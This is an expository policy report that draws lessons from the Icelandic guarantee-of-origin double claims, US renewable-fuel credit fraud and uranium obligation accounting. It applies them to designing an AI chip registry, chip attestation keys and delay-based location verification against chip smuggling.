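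The 2012 repair had nominally been in place for a decade when a journalist, Hanno Böck, showed in November 2022 that it wasn't working. AIB opened an inquiry in January 2023 and suspended Iceland's exports in late April. AIB (2023) explained that large customers were claiming renewable consumption while the guarantees for it had been exported. In Industry Decarbonization's *The Trouble with European Green Electricity Certificates*, Böck quotes AIB's secretary general as saying that AIB had already been trying for several years to strengthen Iceland's disclosure rules.

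AIB's panel couldn't compel anyone to take part, had no authority to question the power companies, and never got a full set of data. The Icelandic regulator stopped answering its emails. Landsnet said it had no authority over what consumers claim. The panel still concluded that Landsnet had failed in its duties, because Landsnet must have known about the smelters' claims and kept issuing guarantees for years.

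Iceland's regulator, the National Energy Authority, disagreed that anybody had broken the European rules. According to its report *Assessing Iceland's Guarantees of Origin* (2023), those rules prohibit double counting but neither define nor prohibit double claiming. The authority found that no large user had enough guarantees to back its claims for 2022, and that those making the claims were breaking an Icelandic regulation, but it had no power to enforce that regulation against consumers.

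Alcoa told Böck that it doesn't use guarantees. It follows the location-based method of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for company emissions, which calculates a company's emissions from the average electricity mix of its grid. This defense is reasonable, because Alcoa signed a forty-year power contract in 2003, long before Iceland issued guarantees, and the power physically reaching its smelter is renewable. The German buyer also has a legal right to claim the renewable power, so the mistake is to accept both methods and add up the results.

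AIB lifted the suspension in early June and closed the case in November. One smelter company changed the wording on its website. Iceland's net exports of guarantees reached about 19 TWh in the first ten months of 2023, more than in any earlier year. Norway exports several times as much, and Industry Decarbonization cites three analyses that found the same double claims there. AIB hasn't opened an inquiry into Norway.

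### Biodiesel that nobody made

Every Icelandic guarantee corresponded to real electricity, but companies in the United States sold credits for millions of gallons of fuel that never existed.

American law requires refiners and fuel importers to add a certain volume of renewable fuel to the fuel supply each year. For each gallon, a producer of renewable fuel generates between 1 and 1.7 credits, called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs), depending on the fuel. A RIN starts out attached to the fuel, but a company that blends the fuel with petroleum can detach the RIN and sell it separately. A refiner without enough renewable fuel of its own buys RINs and retires them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program.

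Rodney Hailey registered a company near Baltimore, Clean Green Fuel, as a biodiesel producer. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, reports in *Owner of "Clean Green Fuel" Sentenced to Over 12 Years* that he sold more than 35 million RINs between March 2009 and December 2010. The RINs represented 23 million gallons of fuel, but he had made none and had no plant that could make it.

Two EPA inspectors visited Hailey's office in July 2010, sixteen months after the sales began, to follow up on a complaint about false RINs. Hailey couldn't tell them exactly where his plant was. He claimed that he collected waste oil from 2,700 restaurants and that only his drivers knew the restaurants' names, but he couldn't name the drivers. He kept selling RINs until December. The criminal investigation started separately, after somebody told a county police detective about the many luxury cars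 parked outside Hailey's house. EPA charged the company with the violations in the fall of 2011.

Hailey had collected about $9 million, but the buyers lost more than $40 million, and a court ordered him to pay $42 million in restitution. EPA's *Clean Green Fuels, LLC Notice of Violations* lists 24 notices to companies that had used his RINs to meet their own obligations. The prosecutors also said that small biodiesel makers went out of business because nobody would buy their RINs.

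Faster reporting does not appear to have solved the problem. In July 2010, EPA replaced quarterly or yearly reporting of transactions with new rules and an electronic database for near-immediate reporting. *Case No. 3* (Kotrba, 2012) reports that EPA accused a Houston company, Green Diesel, of generating more than 60 million invalid RINs over the following year, beginning two weeks after the new rules took effect.

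The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023) reports nearly 339 million fraudulent RINs since the program began, sold for about $87 million. The dollar figure looks too low, because three cases alone come to $117 million. Hailey took in $9 million, and another set of companies, described below, took in $57 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Houston Man Sentenced to More Than 10 Years in Prison*, a court ordered Philip Rivkin to forfeit $51 million for generating and selling fraudulent credits, though a forfeiture order isn't quite the same as sales revenue. The official figures also cover only the fraud that EPA found.

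EPA now requires an engineer to visit each plant when it registers and every three years afterwards, and an outside auditor to review the company's records annually. EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) set up voluntary verification of the RINs themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Background on Renewable Identification Numbers under the Renewable Fuel Standard*, a refiner that unknowingly uses bad RINs escapes penalties if an approved auditor has verified them, but it must still buy replacements.

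These checks make it much harder to register a plant that doesn't exist, but they are weaker against operators who overstate a real plant's output. A manager and his employer did this with biodiesel and generated more than $7 million in false credits, according to the Justice Department's account in Biodiesel Magazine's *Florida man sentenced for biofuel fraud conspiracy* (2025).

Producers have to tell EPA how much fuel they can make, so EPA could have used those figures to catch some exaggerations. To test whether the system used them, the Inspector General's auditors set up a fictional company in EPA's test database, registered a plant with zero capacity, and generated 1,000 RINs. A manager in the responsible office didn't know of any rule that would have prevented this. EPA agreed to start comparing output with capacity by March 2024, almost fifteen years after Hailey's first sale.

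### The same fuel, counted repeatedly

Real fuel can produce false credits if a company counts the same gallons more than once. Gen-X Energy Group, a biodiesel company in Washington State, and its partners fraudulently generated more than 71 million renewable fuel credits, called RINs, between 2012 and 2015. Part of the scheme was "rounding", in which they drove the same fuel back and forth between plants. Each time a truck arrived, the plant could record its load as new raw material and claim credits for turning it into fuel.

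This fraud is harder to detect than Hailey's. A visiting inspector would have seen a plant, trucks and tanks of liquid. Examining a gallon of biodiesel doesn't reveal that somebody has already claimed credits for it, especially if it closely resembles the fats and oils it came from.

The buyers had also paid for protection. EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* states that approved auditors had verified most of the suspect RINs from Gen-X and a second company, Southern Resources and Commodities. The auditor was Genscape. According to EPA's account, reproduced by the EPA Office of Inspector General, Genscape noticed very odd patterns of trucks coming and going, suspected that finished fuel was returning as raw material, and documented what it found. It told Gen-X to make changes in April 2014 but still verified the RINs that September.

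Genscape replied that the producers had misled it too, and that it had acted in good faith. EPA moved to revoke Genscape's approval in 2017, did so in 2019, and ordered it to replace more than 69 million RINs. Genscape appealed, and the two sides settled on 24 million in 2022, eight years after the auditor first raised the problem with Gen-X.

The producer pays for the audit, which EPA recognized from the start as a conflict of interest. The Inspector General found that auditors could also sell the same producers other services, such as the engineering reviews, and so end up checking their own work. Competition makes the problem worse. In *Approaches to sustainability compliance and verification for forest biomass*, Majer, van Dam and colleagues (2023) warn of a race to the bottom, in which stricter certification schemes lose business to laxer ones and audit teams are chosen to keep costs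 down. They add that even skilled auditors do poor work if they have too little time or a badly defined task.

The penalties gave buyers only a modest reason to be careful. Across the program, 68 companies that bought fraudulent RINs paid about $8.1 million in civil penalties on 164 million of them, or about 5 cents each. Gen-X and its partners had sold theirs for an average of 80 cents each. The cost of buying replacements was a stronger deterrent, but it could fall on a company that had been deceived as well as on one that hadn't checked.

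### What the databases do well

None of these schemes depended on using the same certificate twice. That is the kind of double counting people usually worry about, and registries have become good at preventing it.

EPA originally gave every RIN a unique 38-digit code, which companies had to copy correctly from one document to the next. Companies found the codes confusing and made mistakes that were hard to find and correct. The electronic database replaced the codes with accounts. The buyer and the seller each enter the trade, and the system transfers the RINs only if the two entries match. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the system stops a refiner from using RINs that are retired, expired or duplicated. The European registries likewise cancel a guarantee once a supplier has used it. The Icelandic regulator's narrow statement that it found no double counting is probably correct.

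The database still depends on prompt and complete entries. EPA's rules give companies five or ten business days to report, but the system required them to explain a late entry only after thirty. In 2021, companies entered two dozen transactions nearly 250 business days late. Nobody can screen a trade until it is in the system, and by then the buyer may have resold the RINs.

EPA staff told the Inspector General that the agency's controls, along with buyers' own caution, gave sufficient assurance. The figures partly support them. Companies traded more than 25 billion renewable fuel credits (RINs) in 2022, compared with 339 million known fraudulent ones in the program's whole history. But trading figures count a RIN every time it changes hands, and nobody knows how many false ones went undetected, so the two numbers don't give an error rate. The responsible division spent only about $3.8 million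 a year to implement and oversee a market worth $38 billion.

### Uranium that stays put while its label moves

Governments themselves have separated a label from the strategic material it was attached to. Countries that export uranium, such as Australia and Canada, require buyers to use it peacefully, keep it under international safeguards, and get permission before reprocessing it or passing it to another country. Officials call these conditions an "obligation" to the supplier country, and they record the obligation against the uranium at every stage.

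Processing plants mix uranium from many mines, and nobody can pick out the Australian atoms afterwards, so officials use two accounting principles. Under the principle of equivalence, a plant that has mixed Australian uranium with other uranium designates an equal amount of the mixture as Australian-obligated. It can't substitute something of lower quality, such as natural uranium for enriched uranium. Under the principle of proportionality, a product takes on obligations in proportion to those of its ingredients. If 30 percent of the uranium in a batch of reactor fuel is Australian-obligated, so is 30 percent of the plutonium that forms in it.

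An obligation exchange extends the principle of equivalence to uranium that was never mixed. Suppose one power company has 10 tons of Australian-obligated uranium at its plant, and another has 10 tons of Canadian-obligated uranium at a plant in the same country. If the chemical form and enrichment match and the authorities agree, the companies can exchange the obligations instead of moving heavy cylinders of a hazardous compound between the plants.

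This passes the test for a decoupled credit. Quantities of uranium of the same quality can be added together, each side gives up exactly what the other gains, and both plants are in a place where the supplier countries have already agreed to let their uranium go. International inspectors also check the physical material, whatever its label, through the material balances described in a later section, so the uranium stays on their books even if a clerk records its obligation incorrectly.

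An obligation lets Australia say that an amount of uranium equal to its exports remains in peaceful use, but it doesn't prove where the uranium from any mine went. Critics also object that a country with nuclear weapons can run its power stations on imported uranium and keep more of its own for weapons. This can happen even if every obligation is recorded correctly, because the records don't cover the country's unlabeled uranium.

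### Which of these failures chips would share

Hailey's fraud would be very difficult to repeat at the point where chips enter a registry. Almost anyone could claim to make biodiesel, as Hailey did from an office near Baltimore, but a false claim to make H100s would be easy to spot. Chipmakers' production records also show the maximum number of chips that could exist. Advanced AI chips are a very narrow category, which fits Straub and colleagues' recommendation to start certificate schemes with a few narrowly defined uses, because consistent rules and oversight become harder as a scheme spreads.

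False entries are much more likely further along the chain. A company that has smuggled 1,000 chips out of its data center needs the registry to keep listing them there, so, like Hailey, it has records of goods that aren't there. A visit at registration wouldn't help, since the chips were there at the time. The smuggler who staged a Malaysian data center for inspectors would have passed such a visit. A visit every three years, which EPA requires for fuel plants, wouldn't help either, because a truck can empty a server hall in a few days.

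An operator could also do the equivalent of rounding by showing inspectors a set of chips at one site and then moving them to the next site before the inspectors arrive. This is much easier to detect with chips than with fuel, because inspectors can compare serial numbers between sites or query the chips at every site at the same time. A chip that appears twice reveals the scheme. Inspectors lose this advantage if they only count servers over several visits.

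Chips are also valuable enough to check individually. The average RIN traded in 2022 was worth about $1.50, so EPA could never have checked each one, whereas a server full of AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the high price of chips also makes falsifying their records more profitable.

The problem of used credits being resold hardly applies to chips, which can be used repeatedly. The corresponding risk is that an owner reports a chip as broken or scrapped and then sells it. A registry that deleted the chip on the owner's word would help hide it, so it would need evidence that the chip was destroyed.

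The Icelandic problem is unlikely to arise over who owns a chip, but it could easily arise over computation. When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the cloud company can report the work because it happened in its building, and the developer can report it because it ordered the work. Adding up both reports would count the work twice. If reporting brings burdensome duties, each may instead leave it to the other, and the work would go unreported. Iceland had a rule about who could make the claim, but no authority had power over the people making it. A regulator of compute would need that power over the companies that rent chips as well as those that run the data centers.

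Chip buyers have less reason than refiners to check certificates. A refiner with worthless RINs had to buy new ones, so it had a reason to ask questions and complain. The final buyer of a smuggled chip has a working chip and no interest in whether its papers are genuine. Auditors would face much the same temptations as Genscape if the data centers they inspect choose and pay them.

In the cases where the discovery is documented, the warning came from a complaint and a large number of luxury cars in a neighborhood, from an auditor watching trucks, and from a journalist reading advertisements, never from the registry's own checks. Böck's case was easy to confirm because AIB publishes how many guarantees each country exports. A chip registry would probably keep most of its figures confidential, for good commercial and security reasons, so outsiders would have much less to compare with what they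 see.

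## Building a chip registry

A registry needs one entry for each chip, and someone has to keep that entry accurate as owners move, repair, sell and scrap the chip. Much of the design depends on what the registry counts as one chip.

### The unit and the point of entry

An AI chip takes several forms before it reaches a data center. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Manufacturers package one or more dies with memory and mount the package on a circuit board to make a module. A server usually holds eight modules. In some newer systems, the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, has 72 B200 chips and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.6 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

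The packaged chip is the best unit for a registry to count, because it is the smallest part that someone can put in another machine and use. Counting dies would inflate the total, because some dies fail their tests and a B200 contains two. Servers and racks are easier for an inspector to count, but an owner can remove the modules and the server's entry will still look correct. Each chip's entry should be tied to an identifier fixed in the chip itself, since a repair shop can move the package to a board with a different label.

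Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but they say it is still unclear how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) would accept either a physical or a digital identifier. He proposes a registry as the first phase of an international agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

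The packager should make each chip's first registry entry right after the final test, when the chip is known to work but hasn't been sold. The foundry's shipment records then give the regulator an independent upper limit on how many chips the packager could have made. Suppose a foundry sends a packager 10,000 H100 dies. The packager registers 8,900 chips, reports 900 rejects and still has 100 dies in stock. That leaves 100 dies unexplained, and the regulator can ask the packager about that batch.

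Sastry and colleagues call chips from a secret factory "ghost chips", by analogy with guns that have no serial number. They think such a factory would be very hard to build because almost nobody can make advanced chips. A known foundry could also leave part of its output unrecorded. They think this is unlikely, and suggest that instruments on the production line or a review of the foundry's material purchases could reveal it.

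The United States already requires some reports from foundries, for a somewhat different reason. A foundry often can't tell what a customer's die will become. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer could order a die with just under that many transistors and have another company package it into a product above the export threshold. The foundry's contract might also forbid it to analyze the design.

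The January 2025 rule presumes that certain advanced chips need a license, wherever they are going. Foundries and packagers can overcome the presumption if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved the chip's designer, if an approved packager vouches for the finished chip, or if the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer. BIS's *15 CFR Part 743* requires reports from foundries that make such chips for authorized designers. BIS wanted better reporting on newer customers, who might pose a higher risk of diversion. A full registry would also need reports on chips made for established designers, who account for most AI chips.

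BIS tightened these rules in November 2026. Foundries and packagers now need a license for certain advanced chips, whatever the destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a designer with headquarters in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so its production faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved the designer. The rule gives BIS more control over who can have chips made, which is different from knowing where each chip goes afterwards.

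### What one entry contains

A workable entry would need roughly the following fields.

| Field | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number assigned at packaging | Two entries for one chip |
| Model and TPP | H100, about 15,800 | Wrong totals against a legal threshold |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Leasing firm in Singapore, parent in Texas | Hidden foreign control |
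| Custodian | Data center operator in Johor | Assuming that the owner has the chip |
| Position | Site, server and slot | Two chips listed in one slot |
| Status | Installed, in transit, in repair, missing or destroyed | Counting broken or lost chips as working |
| Authorization | License number or exemption | Confusing lawful exports with diversion |
| History | Each change, with its date and who confirmed it | Overwriting old evidence |

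The registry needs separate fields for a chip's owner and custodian because they are often different companies. The chip's history shows an investigator who finds that a chip is missing who last confirmed having it. An identity in a database is only useful if it matches the chip in the server. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, so some designs use secret keys inside the chips.

### Who reports a transfer

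Under the scheme Sastry and colleagues outline, producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use it to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluated an American registry before the 2024 election, separates the registration of new chips from the reporting of later transfers. Registration would be fairly simple because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would need to work with only two or three companies.

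Transfer reports would be harder to get. American law already required American companies to report transfers of some goods, such as defense equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. BIS could demand such reports by threatening to deny American chips to companies that refused, but Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object to this as overreach.

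The 95 percent is also a share of sales. Most other designers rent out time on their chips instead of selling them, so a registry that collected reports only from Nvidia and AMD would miss those chips.

Belfield would begin with reports from at least six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These include several companies that design chips for their own use, but not AMD, the server makers, the resellers or the smaller cloud companies. In the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, a six-company registry would have recorded Nvidia's sales but not where the chips went afterward.

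In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global registry as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing training runs above a compute threshold. The system would also check buyers, track key materials and limit chip production. It would need much wider coverage than export controls do, because a single country outside it could host a forbidden run. They don't assume that governments are ready to agree to this.

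The proposals also differ on who would run the registry. Convergence Analysis would have BIS run it, and Belfield would have the United States and its allies do so. A national agency can compel companies on its own territory and has to trust fewer people with confidential data. But if each country keeps its own registry, a chip that is exported while its old entry stays open will appear in two registries. Countries would have to share at least the serial numbers to catch this.

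Whoever runs the registry, a transfer should take effect only when both sides confirm it, as in EPA's database for fuel credits. Until the buyer confirms the serial numbers of the chips that arrived, the seller remains the recorded holder. Belfield adds a rule that the latest holder in the chain of custody is responsible if someone diverts a chip, which gives both companies a reason to be careful. A reseller would stay liable for chips it sold without reporting the sale, and a buyer that signed for 500 chips without counting them would become liable for any missing from the boxes.

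A smuggler can evade this rule by having a shell company sign for the chips and then abandoning it, which leaves the latest holder with no money and no staff. The rule would work better if a seller that skipped its know-your-customer check stayed liable alongside the buyer, or if new holders had to post a deposit based on the chips' value.

### One server, three entries

Honest reports can also produce a badly wrong total. Suppose a server maker builds a server with eight H100s and registers it under its own serial number. A reseller buys the server and registers it under a stock number. The data center that hosts it registers it again under an asset tag. A registry that adds up these entries shows 24 chips instead of eight.

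Six months later, chip 3 fails. A technician replaces its module with one that carries chip 9. The host reports the new chip, but nobody closes the registry entry for chip 3.

| Event | Sum of the entries | Different chips | Chips in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker enters the server | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reseller enters it | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Host enters it | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Host adds chip 9 | 25 | 9 | 8 |

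To remove the error, the registry has to allow only one open entry per chip, under the chip's own serial number, and only one chip per slot. The reseller and the host then have to update the eight existing entries instead of creating sixteen new ones, which reduces the total from 25 to 9. Before the host can enter chip 9 in slot 3, it has to record where chip 3 went. It lists chip 3 as "in repair", which leaves 8 chips installed. Removing duplicate server numbers would not have helped, because each company used a different number for the same machine.

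Entries left open for replaced chips inflate the registry's total, but they do more harm by making secret sales harder to detect. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips replaces 3 percent of them each year and never closes the old entries. After three years, the registry lists about 9,000 chips that the operator no longer has. The operator can truthfully tell an auditor that those chips broke and the manufacturer replaced them, but an operator that had secretly sold 9,000 working chips could give the same explanation.

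### Repair, resale, theft and scrapping

Belfield wants the registry to follow chips from fabrication to destruction, so it needs rules for more than ordinary sales. A chip sent out for repair changes custodian but not owner, so the host should report the shipment and the repair depot should confirm its arrival. If no depot confirms arrival within a few weeks, the registry should list the chip as missing. The manufacturer may send the host a different chip and later install the repaired one in another customer's server. The repaired chip has to keep its original entry, or it will appear to be new.

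The buyer and seller both confirm a resale, as they do a first sale. Company takeovers are easier to overlook, because the chips stay in the same racks and the holder's name may not change. If a Chinese company buys a Malaysian data center operator, the ultimate parent changes for every chip the operator owns. The operator should have to report this as promptly as it would report a shipment.

After a theft, the holder should have a day or two to report the serial numbers. The registry should keep listing the chips as missing so that a repair depot or later buyer can recognize them. A theft report alone should not end the holder's liability, since a smuggler could file one for chips it had sold.

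An owner who scraps chips should provide evidence from someone else, such as a recycler that records each serial number before crushing the chips. A bribed recycler could still sign for chips it never received, so the registry should permanently keep the entry for any chip reported destroyed, and staff should investigate if its serial number turns up again.

### Monthly reports and Malaysia's disclosure rule

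The United States began to collect parts of such a record in November 2026. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review. Many of the data centers there supplied computing power to China. The BIS rule that limits this remote access also requires a license to send advanced chips to those four countries or Brazil. The government can add countries later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

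BIS decides on applications case by case. It considers how well each country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates on enforcement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so one Malaysian company may need permission from BIS to sell chips to another. This partly provides the control over foreign transfers that Convergence Analysis had thought would require a drastic expansion of American rules.

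Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports on the transactions. Each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so a chip that arrives on 1 December may not appear in one until January, by which time a dishonest operator could have moved it.

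The fields National Law Review lists include a SKU (a code for a type of product) but no serial number. Suppose BIS receives a report of 4,000 H100s going to one company in Johor in March and another of 4,000 going to a second company there in April. The reports alone don't show whether these are the same chips. If BIS adds up the quantities, it could count the same chips twice, like the registry that counted one server three times.

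Law firms disagree about who has to file reports. A&O Shearman says the exporter must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the exempt recipients must. A&O Shearman's account is more specific, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises companies to work out who must report. The uncertainty could leave BIS with duplicate reports or none.

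The exemption also rests on the assumption that American-owned companies are safer. That is probably true on average, but the Super Micro case involves an American company.

Malaysia plans to require data centers to disclose their GPU imports and power use, its trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare the declared imports with American export records. Power use offers a rough check on the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8,000 of them running at full power need about 5.6 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A data center that declares 8,000 H100s but never uses more than 2 megawatts either leaves many of them idle or doesn't have them.

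Import figures cover only the chips that enter Malaysia, so they won't show whether chips are being smuggled out of the country, as is suspected. To detect that, Malaysian officials would have to ask each data center repeatedly which chips it still has.

### Old chips and foreign chips

Any chip registry will start with a large stock of existing chips unregistered. Epoch's estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Sastry and colleagues propose tracking new cutting-edge chips. The argument for starting with these is that old chips become less useful for frontier training as training runs grow. Belfield expects the largest training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-equivalents if current trends continue. A developer would struggle to assemble that much computing power from old chips unnoticed.

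This is a good answer for a regulator that cares only about the largest models. It is less convincing for one that uses a fixed compute threshold, because a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 30,000 H100s, and 22 million H100s would be enough for more than 700 of those runs at once.

A registry could capture many old chips through an amnesty, followed by a ban on reselling or repairing unregistered ones. Manufacturers' sales records would help officials check owners' claims. Without that check, smugglers could make diverted chips look legitimate by registering them as old stock.

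Chips made outside the registry's reach are harder to include. Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China, and an American registry can't require a Chinese factory to report its output. Owners of Ascend chips outside China also have a reason not to register them, because doing so could give prosecutors evidence against them. In May 2025, BIS warned that using the chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the chips' makers probably used American technology or software, so they probably needed a license, and that American rules forbid people to use goods produced in violation of those rules.

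Belfield argued in 2024 that advanced chipmaking remained concentrated in the United States and its allies, and that a fully independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. He also described smuggling as relatively small and insignificant, which Epoch's later estimate makes doubtful. But China can add a good deal of computing power before its supply chain is fully independent. Leaving Chinese-made chips out of the registry matters little for export control, which aims to follow American technology. An agreement with China, however, could not leave them out, so China would have to register its own production and let others check it.

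### Secrecy and staff

A complete registry would reveal which companies are expanding, where their data centers are and how quickly they are replacing old equipment. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government database of compute use would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that staff who move from the regulator to a company could take valuable knowledge with them. Both concerns also apply to a chip registry.

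Their main safeguard is to limit what the registry covers. They point out that American businesses already have to report cash receipts above $10,000, and suggest tracking only the types or volumes of chips that raise fewer concerns about individuals' privacy. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Limiting the registry is a strong answer to fears about personal privacy, because very few individuals own chips like the H100. It does little to protect commercial secrets, because the large companies with the most to hide own most of the chips it would cover. Strict limits on who can read individual entries would help, but would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

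Convergence Analysis considered BIS severely underfunded and doubted that it could enforce a registry without more money. A president can order BIS to create one but generally needs Congress to fund it. The group's proposal therefore included more funding, and it argued that registration would cost little because BIS would deal with only a few chipmakers. Belfield proposed random audits to save money, since a large data center needs so many chips that an auditor wouldn't have to check each one.

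Most of the registry's work would probably be resolving mismatches between buyers' and sellers' reports. Suppose manufacturers ship 5 million AI chips a year and each chip changes hands three times. An ordinary database can handle 15 million transfers a year, but if the buyer and seller disagree about 1 percent of them, staff have 150,000 discrepancies a year to resolve. An analyst who settles 20 each working day gets through about 4,600 a year, so the registry would need 33 analysts. At a mismatch rate of 5 percent, it would need more than 160. The number of analysts could be lower, because a single mistake often affects a whole shipment, but Congress would have to pay for them every year.

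## Proving which chip it is and where it is

A cryptographic key inside a chip lets registry staff check the hardware itself when a buyer and a seller disagree about which chips arrived. Without it, staff can only compare the two companies' records. The time the chip takes to reply to a message also sets an upper limit on how far it can be from the sender.

### A key inside the chip

At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that ordinary software on the server can't read, and signs a device certificate for the matching public key. The registry copies that public key into the chip's entry.

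Months later, an inspector wants to know whether the chip that a Johor data center calls chip 3 is the one that left the factory under that number. The check goes as follows:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip adds a report of its state, such as its firmware version, and signs the challenge and the report with its secret key.
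3. The chip returns the signed reply along with its device certificate.
4. The inspector's computer checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature on the reply.
5. It confirms that the reply contains the challenge it just sent and that the public key matches the one in the registry.

The certificate prevents an operator from making up a key and claiming it belongs to an H100. The challenge has to be fresh because otherwise the operator could record a genuine reply, sell the chip, and play the recording to every later inspector.

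This corrects the duplicate entries for the server that three companies registered separately, which gave its eight chips 24 entries. If the registry challenges all 24 entries, the chips sign their replies with only eight different keys, so staff can merge the duplicates without deciding whose asset tag is right. A repaired chip that comes back on a new board in another customer's server still has its old key, so it can't enter the registry as a new chip.

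Attestation helps much less when a chip never responds. The chip may be broken, switched off, on a network without internet access, or running behind a firewall in Shenzhen. Staff will notice a missing response only if they have a list of the chips that should have responded. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry.

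Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at one site and 120 of them stop responding in a month. If 3 percent of chips fail each year, about 25 should fail in a month, so the operator has to account for about 95 more. The operator could show the inspector the chips or produce a receipt from a repair depot. An operator who secretly sold ten chips a month could still pass them off as failures, unless someone also examined the broken chips.

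Research has shown that someone who has physical possession of the hardware can compromise attestation keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, based on measurable physical differences between chips of the same model. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A registry would need to distinguish millions of nearly identical chips and still recognize each one after years of wear.

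### The delay bound

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. Suppose that a landmark server, a computer whose location the checker already knows, sends a challenge and receives the signed reply *t* seconds later. The signal has gone to the chip and back, so it has covered at least twice the distance *d* between them:

2*d* ≤ *c* × *t*, and therefore *d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

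where *c* is the speed of light. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds (ms), the bound is 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 km. The chip must be within 750 km of the landmark.

The operator can't make a distant chip look closer by preparing its reply early, because the reply has to contain a random number that the landmark generates when it sends the challenge. Relaying the challenge through a computer near the landmark doesn't help either, since the signal still has to reach the chip and return, and the extra stop adds delay.

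A prompt reply can prove that a chip is near a place, but a late one can't prove that it is far away. Replies are often late by accident, because a server is busy or a network is congested, and they are easy to delay on purpose. A reply that takes 40 ms could come from a chip 6,000 km away or from a nearby chip with a bad connection.

The table applies the bound to a landmark in Singapore.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Where the chip might be |
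|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or the nearest Indonesian islands |
| 5 ms | 750 km | As far as northern peninsular Malaysia |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | Much of Southeast Asia, but neither mainland China nor Hainan |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | Nearly anywhere in China |

A data center in Johor is close to Singapore and almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so its chips have plenty of time to reply and still show that they aren't there. Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. Even with a landmark in Hanoi, a chip would have to reply within about 0.9 ms to rule out China, including the time it takes to sign the reply.

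Since interference can only slow a genuine reply, the checker should send many challenges and keep the fastest time. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post that converts ping times between cloud servers into distances, explains that honest operators would otherwise face false alarms, because congestion changes from moment to moment and a fixed allowance for it is often wrong. The post suggests measuring separate parts of the delay during each check.

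### Landmarks, cables and the H100 trials

Internet traffic mostly travels through glass fiber, where light moves at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip at the end of a perfectly straight 500 km cable signed instantly, its reply would arrive after 5 ms, and the checker would place the chip within 750 km. With one landmark, the bound on a fiber connection is therefore at best one and a half times the true distance. Using the speed of light in glass would give a tighter bound, but someone with a microwave radio link, which is faster than fiber, could then make a chip appear closer than it is.

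Cables rarely run straight. Suppose a chip is 50 km from a landmark, but their networks exchange traffic in a distant city, so the signal covers 900 km of cable each way. The round trip takes 9 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 1,350 km of the landmark. In this case, adding a landmark on the chip's own network would help more than buying faster equipment.

Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the distance limit of each one. If two landmarks are 1,000 km apart, with the chip midway between them, and each receives a reply in 5 ms, the two circles overlap in a lens about 500 km wide and 1,100 km long. A third landmark off to one side would cut off part of the lens's length.

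Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a working system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at roughly $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the upper figure is only about the price of 30 AI servers. In its own paper, IAPS had expected a much lower cost, less than $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years.

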